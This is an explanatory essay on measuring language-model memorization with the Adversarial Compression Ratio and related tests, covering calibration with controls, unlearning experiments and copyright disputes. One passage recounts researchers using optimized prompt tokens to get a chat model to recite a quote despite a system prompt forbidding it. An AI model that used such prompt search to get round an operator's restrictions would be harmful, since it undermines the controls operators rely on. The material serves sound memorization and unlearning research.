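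Cooper and colleagues used a "repeat after me" prompt to have a chat model repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second, so success with this prompt is not evidence of memorization, and no special rule is needed to exclude such prompts.

They also ran the completion test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. When a match required only ten tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so the false-positive rate was roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization rate. When a match required 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the old passages and one of the new ones, which turned out not to be new text. Most of the famous quotes in the ACR experiments are closer to ten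 tokens long than to 50.

To turn such a comparison into a decision about one text $s$, they rank its score among those of $N$ controls $W_1,\dots,W_N$:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\operatorname{score}(W_i)\ge \operatorname{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

If a text is unseen, like the controls, this value has at most a 1% chance of being 1% or lower. With N controls, the value can't be lower than 1/(N+1), even for a text with a higher ratio than every control, so the number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. The Gretzky line has a higher ratio than Brunson's remark, but with one control its value is 1/2, which is almost no evidence of memorization.

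Nobody has calibrated ACR this way in the work described here. To keep false positives at 1%, a tester would need at least 99 sayings that first appeared after the model's training as controls, and would count a quote as memorized only if its ratio were higher than all of theirs. The threshold would then depend on the model, the search and the kind of text, instead of being 1 in every case. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that MiniPrompt takes a few minutes on one graphics processor for a highly compressible text and a small model, and up to about ten hours for a text that needs a long prompt. Most controls would need long prompts, so running 99 of them could take as long as six weeks on one processor. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would require 999 controls.

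Finding good controls may be harder than paying for the computation. New sayings often rework old ones, so the model's training data may contain another version of a control. Including such a control raises the threshold and makes the test too cautious. Controls that are less predictable than the famous quotes lower the threshold, so the test counts too many texts as memorized. The 1% false-positive rate applies to each text separately, so a tester who tries 100 unseen quotes should still expect about one false positive.

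### Other measures based on compression

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object to judging memorization by what a tester can get a model to output. The right prompt can make a model output almost any string. They argue that limiting the prompt's length doesn't separate memorization from general ability, because a model can answer a sum it has never seen.

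They measure memorization in bits instead, by asking how much more probable a text is under the model than under a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\operatorname{mem}(x)\approx\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the model under test needs 10, the model under test has memorized 50 bits of it, whereas if both need 10, it has memorized nothing. By this measure, GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. For real text, the reference was a larger model trained on much more data, including the tested model's training data. Such a reference may also encode famous quotes in few bits, in which case the quotes would score close to zero, much as they do under counterfactual memorization.

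Morris and colleagues mention that their framework could use prompt search as its compression method. Seen this way, ACR lacks a reference for comparison. Cooper and colleagues would supply a baseline by testing other texts on the same model, and Morris and colleagues by testing the same text on another model. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence. They reply that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-copies of training data from their supposedly unseen texts, and that the failure of one test is no evidence against another that has been properly calibrated.

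Schwarzschild and colleagues had considered using probabilities but decided against it, partly because a model's owner can rescale its probabilities without changing its greedy output. They also thought a ratio of token counts would be easier to explain to people without technical training.

Another approach is to measure only how compressible the text is, without using the model. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, found that a single passage's compressibility is only weakly related to how closely a model reproduces it, with a correlation of about 0.6. When they pooled passages that the model reproduced equally well and measured the variety of tokens in each pool, the correlation rose above 0.9. The pooled measure is useful for describing a dataset, but not for deciding whether a model has memorized a particular text.

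Schwarzschild, Feng, Maini and Kolter, but not Lipton, worked on a faster successor to ACR. In *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace the prompt with a single "soft token", a list of numbers fed directly to the model that need not correspond to any real token. Adjusting these numbers smoothly is much easier than swapping whole tokens. But one unrestricted soft token can make a model output any text of reasonable length, so prompt length no longer measures memorization. Instead, they build the soft token as a mixture of real tokens and count how many real tokens the mixture needs to produce the text. The fewer it needs for a text of a given length, the more likely the model is to have memorized the text. On the same four kinds of text as in the original checks, the new ratio had a correlation of 0.72 with ACR.

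Feng and colleagues also compared a model with and without training on the text, which the ACR paper does not do. They trained Pythia on biographies of 180 invented authors, held back those of 20 more, and compared the model before and after. The mixtures became smaller for facts the model had seen 20 times. They did not change detectably for the held-back authors, although the model's ordinary prediction error fell, presumably because all the biographies were written in a similar way. Feng and colleagues concede that their ratio has no well-calibrated threshold, whereas they consider ACR calibrated at 1. Brunson's remark is a reason to doubt that ACR is calibrated either.

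## What can the test prove about unlearning and copyright?

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed ACR for disputes in which a company has a reason to hide what its model has memorized. A person may demand that the company delete their data, or a publisher may sue over copied text. The company can stop the model from producing the text in ordinary use while leaving the text in the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this the "illusion of compliance". They tried ACR on three models that had supposedly forgotten something.

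### Forbidding famous quotes

In the first case, the model's weights stayed the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues used MiniPrompt to find two tokens that, when added to a request for a famous quote, made Llama-2-7B-chat produce a particular 16-word quote. They then gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions that a chatbot's operator puts ahead of every conversation) telling it not to give famous quotes, and the model refused the same request. A new search found a few other tokens that brought the quote back.

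They repeated this with five quotes and report an average ratio of 6.54 with the system prompt and 4.74 without it. But they also write that the system prompt made compression slightly harder, which would lower the ratio, so they probably swapped the two figures. Either way, all five quotes had ratios above 1. The ratios seem to count only the added tokens and not the request, which also helps the model produce the quote, so they are not comparable with the ratios for Pythia.

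Schwarzschild and colleagues call this a sanity check, since a model can't forget anything if its weights stay the same. The check does show that one sentence in a system prompt can defeat a completion test. But MiniPrompt normally needs gradients, which require access to the weights. An examiner with that access could usually delete the system prompt and run the completion test again, so ACR is more useful when the company has changed the weights.

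### Forgetting invented authors

The second case uses TOFU, the unlearning benchmark that Maini, Lipton and others built. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so a model can only have learned these facts from the benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on all 4,000 answers, then tried to make it forget 200 of them. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on those 200 answers.

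After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the 200 answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1. After 20 steps, the researchers asked it what the parents of Hina Ameen, an invented author, did for a living. It answered that her father was an environmental scientist and her mother an architect, but the benchmark says they are a real estate agent and a doctor.

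Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the completion test is not a safe measure of forgetting, which seems right because one wrong word is enough to fail it. It is less clear that the high ratios show the model retained the answers. Its wrong answer about Hina Ameen's parents has nearly the same wording as the correct one. The model may have learned that wording from answers about other authors, which the unlearning did not target. A short prompt might then need to supply only the name and the two professions.

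Schwarzschild and colleagues report no comparison with a model that never trained on the 200 answers. Such a model would be easy to make by training Phi-1.5 on only the other 3,800. If MiniPrompt found short prompts for just as many of the 200 answers in that model, the high ratios after unlearning would not be evidence that memorization remained. Feng and colleagues' later test with held-back authors is encouraging, but it used their soft-token ratio instead of ACR.

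### Forgetting Harry Potter

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich reported that they had made Llama-2-chat forget Harry Potter with a little extra training. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the altered model still answered questions in Russian about the books. It also still tended to assign higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones, though by a smaller margin than before. With optimized prompts, Schwarzschild's team elicited 57% of a set of Harry Potter responses from the original model and 50% from the altered one. They also report that nearly as much of the text was compressible after unlearning as before. They cite the same chart for both results, so 57% and 50% may be the compression figures.

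The comparison of correct and wrong answers is good evidence that the model had not forgotten Harry Potter, because the wrong answers serve as a control. But it is only weak evidence that the model had memorized the novels' text, since a model can learn the plot from reviews and encyclopedias. The Russian answers in the paper, such as that Dumbledore is a character in J. K. Rowling's books, are weak evidence of memorization for the same reason.

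The drop from 57% to 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how many such responses one could elicit from a model that had never seen Harry Potter. Unlearning would have removed most of what it could if that figure were 48%, but very little if it were 5%. Training a large model without any Harry Potter would be expensive, but the researchers could have run the same search on new sentences written in the style of the originals.

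### Can a low ratio show that a model has forgotten?

Russinovich later used ACR to test another method. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) try to stop a model from reciting the Harry Potter books, not to make it forget what Harry Potter is. In their standard setup, they train the model to stop favoring every sixth token of a passage while keeping its predictions for the tokens in between the same. Models that had recited more than 360 words of a memorized article reproduced only four or five words afterward. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed, except that one model dropped about two percentage points on one of them.

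The method brought the ratio below 1 for the first five sentences of Harry Potter. Russinovich and Salem also measured reworded versions that the models had never seen and got similar ratios. The Harry Potter experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues lacked this kind of control, but Russinovich and Salem tested only five sentences.

Even so, the model may still retain the passage. The method deliberately preserves the model's predictions for five out of every six tokens, given the true text before them. Most of the passage should therefore be about as predictable as before, and a test based on probabilities might still detect it. Because ACR requires an exact match, a company can lower the ratio by disrupting a few tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticize the completion test for much the same weakness.

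A ratio far above those of matched unseen texts would be good evidence against a company's claim that its model has forgotten a text, but a low ratio can't confirm the claim. Cooper and colleagues say the same of their own calibrated test, which limits false positives but gives no information about false negatives. Russinovich and Salem add that a determined attacker might still extract information about the text from their altered models, for example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions.

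### ACR as evidence in court

In a 2024 workshop version of the ACR paper, which has Ethan Herenstein as an additional author, Schwarzschild and colleagues say they want a metric "to be used as evidence in copyright and fair use cases". (Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission.) Their comparison with comedians implies that it isn't enough to show that a company trained on a text.

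ACR also seems to counter a common defense. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft and showed that ChatGPT could output long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find a Times article on a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough and translating the number into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reply that all the information in the toothpick example comes from the measuring instructions, whereas ChatGPT produced text that was not in the prompt.

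A short prompt is meant to show the same thing, because it is too short to contain the whole text. But predictable sentences may also have short prompts, so a ratio above 1 is not a full answer to Cowen without a comparison to texts the model wasn't trained on.

Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to "regulators and litigators". They tried requiring a higher ratio than SMAZ, a compression program for short strings, achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts then counted as memorized. But SMAZ uses far fewer of the patterns in English than a language model does, so a predictable sentence that wasn't in the training data might still count as memorized. They also suggest comparing against another language model that was certainly not trained on the text, which would deal with this problem better. If the choice is left open, each side in a lawsuit will argue for the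 threshold that suits it. Choosing control texts before anyone runs the test would leave less room for that.

### Is the model itself a copy?

If the law treats a model as containing a copy of a book, making or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text. A court could also order the company to destroy the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that completely removing the book from the model, a seemingly milder remedy, is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

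Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. American law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", either directly or with the help of a machine. A drive with a film on it is a copy, although nobody can see the film by looking at the drive. In their view, a model is also a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of the work from it. A copy does not infringe if the work is out of copyright, its owner has licensed it, or the copying is fair use.

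Lemley and Cooper report that courts in Germany and England have reached opposite results. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organization, against OpenAI, holding that the model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorized. The decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also from 2025, an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photos. The court observed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. The two cases involved different models, media and evidence, so the results don't necessarily conflict on the facts.

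American courts had not decided the question by mid-2026. The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper point out that the office cited no case for this.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily a work can be extracted from a model. Given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all 304 pages, so they think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. The same procedure recovered nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained on it. Between these extremes are works that appear only once in a thousand or more attempts. Lemley and Cooper think the model has memorized these works in the technical sense but probably doesn't contain legal copies of them. This position is narrower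 than the one Cooper took earlier with Grimmelmann. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including two discussed below.

If courts do ask how easy extraction is, ACR will be of limited help. It can show that a short prompt exists, but not that anyone would come across it. MiniPrompt finds such a prompt only by checking every candidate against the target text.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object to extraction evidence more generally because it relies on such prior knowledge. They compare a model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to, which holds all the information in the document but arguably isn't a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether we can observe memorized text, not whether training put it there, and that a properly validated test rules out the prompt as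 the source. Their reply is a good answer on memorization, but it doesn't settle what the law should count as a copy, and ACR has not had that validation.

### What users can get out of a product

In the best-known American rulings on AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from 2025, federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use. The *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. According to Haviv and colleagues, the plaintiffs in both cases also failed to produce enough evidence of infringing outputs. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had earlier claimed that Meta's models were themselves infringing derivative works because they could not function without information from the plaintiffs' books. The judge dismissed that claim as "nonsensical." It did not depend on showing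 that the models had memorized any particular passage.

In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs' expert compared training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its contents. Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, considers this comparison technically defensible but very misleading. The MP3 format discards the same kinds of information from every song, whereas a language model may memorize one book almost completely and almost none of the wording of another. Evidence that it has memorized one work therefore doesn't show that it has memorized others to a similar degree. ACR avoids this problem because it measures one text at a time, but a lawyer could easily misread a "compression ratio" as describing the whole model.

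Sag also argues that fair use depends on memorization that "finds its way into production", not on what the weights contain. On that view, a system prompt or filter that reliably keeps memorized text from users is legally relevant. Schwarzschild and colleagues would call it an illusion of compliance. Both can be right, because Sag is describing the product and Schwarzschild and colleagues are describing the model. Lemley and Cooper similarly suggest that courts might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe. This defense is weaker for a company that releases its weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the system prompt and the filter.

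A measure from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, comes closer to what users might encounter. It starts from the probability $p_z$ that a model, given the opening of a passage, produces the rest in one randomly sampled attempt. To have at least a probability $p$ of seeing the passage once, a user needs $n$ attempts, where

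$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

In one of their examples, greedy decoding misses a passage because a single token is only the model's second choice. Random sampling reproduces the passage 16.2% of the time, so 14 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. For a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts, a user would need about 2,300 for the same chance. A court can compare such a number with what customers do, but an ACR of 3 has no comparable interpretation. However, this measure also assumes that the user already has the opening of the passage.

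### Which text, and how much of it?

Lawyers already cite memorization research in court, and in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) objects to how they use it. His papers test for worst-case leaks of private information and report minimum amounts of memorization. In one court filing, lawyers cited a study of his to argue that only 109 of 175 million generated images were near-copies of training images. Carlini replies that the researchers tested 350,000 training images, generating 500 images for each, so the 109 should be compared with 350,000. He adds that even this rate is weak evidence about copyright, because a search aimed at artworks might have found many more near-copies.

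In a case about GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, the judge gave little weight to another of Carlini's studies, partly because it did not concern the plaintiffs' code. Carlini agrees with the judge and advises lawyers to collect their own evidence. The same objection applies to the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues, although they did have copyright in mind. A court cannot infer from Pythia's ability to produce famous quotes whether another company's model has memorized a particular novel.

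Most of the texts in the ACR experiments are also no longer than a sentence or two, while many lawsuits concern articles or whole books. An expert could test a book sentence by sentence, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain how to combine the results into a finding about the book. Length alone doesn't decide what copyright protects. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention one court that found that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed copyright, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

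Exact matching is a further problem, because infringement under American copyright law depends on whether two works are substantially similar. A model that recites a page with one word changed does not count as having memorized that page under the ACR test, but it may well infringe. Haviv and colleagues give the example of image generators that draw Super Mario in new scenes, which may infringe without resembling any single training image. Memorization also doesn't always infringe copyright, as when a model memorizes a phone number.

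Good controls may exist for the narrower question of whether a model has memorized a passage from a novel. Lemley and Cooper describe tests on books closely matched to the training data, such as sequels that came out after the model was trained. The probability that a model would reproduce passages from these books ranged from 10<sup>-27</sup> to 10<sup>-16</sup>. Because these probabilities are so low, reproducing a passage even once in 1,000 attempts is strong evidence of memorization. An expert who wanted to rely on ACR could run MiniPrompt on the same sequels to see how often their sentences score above 1.
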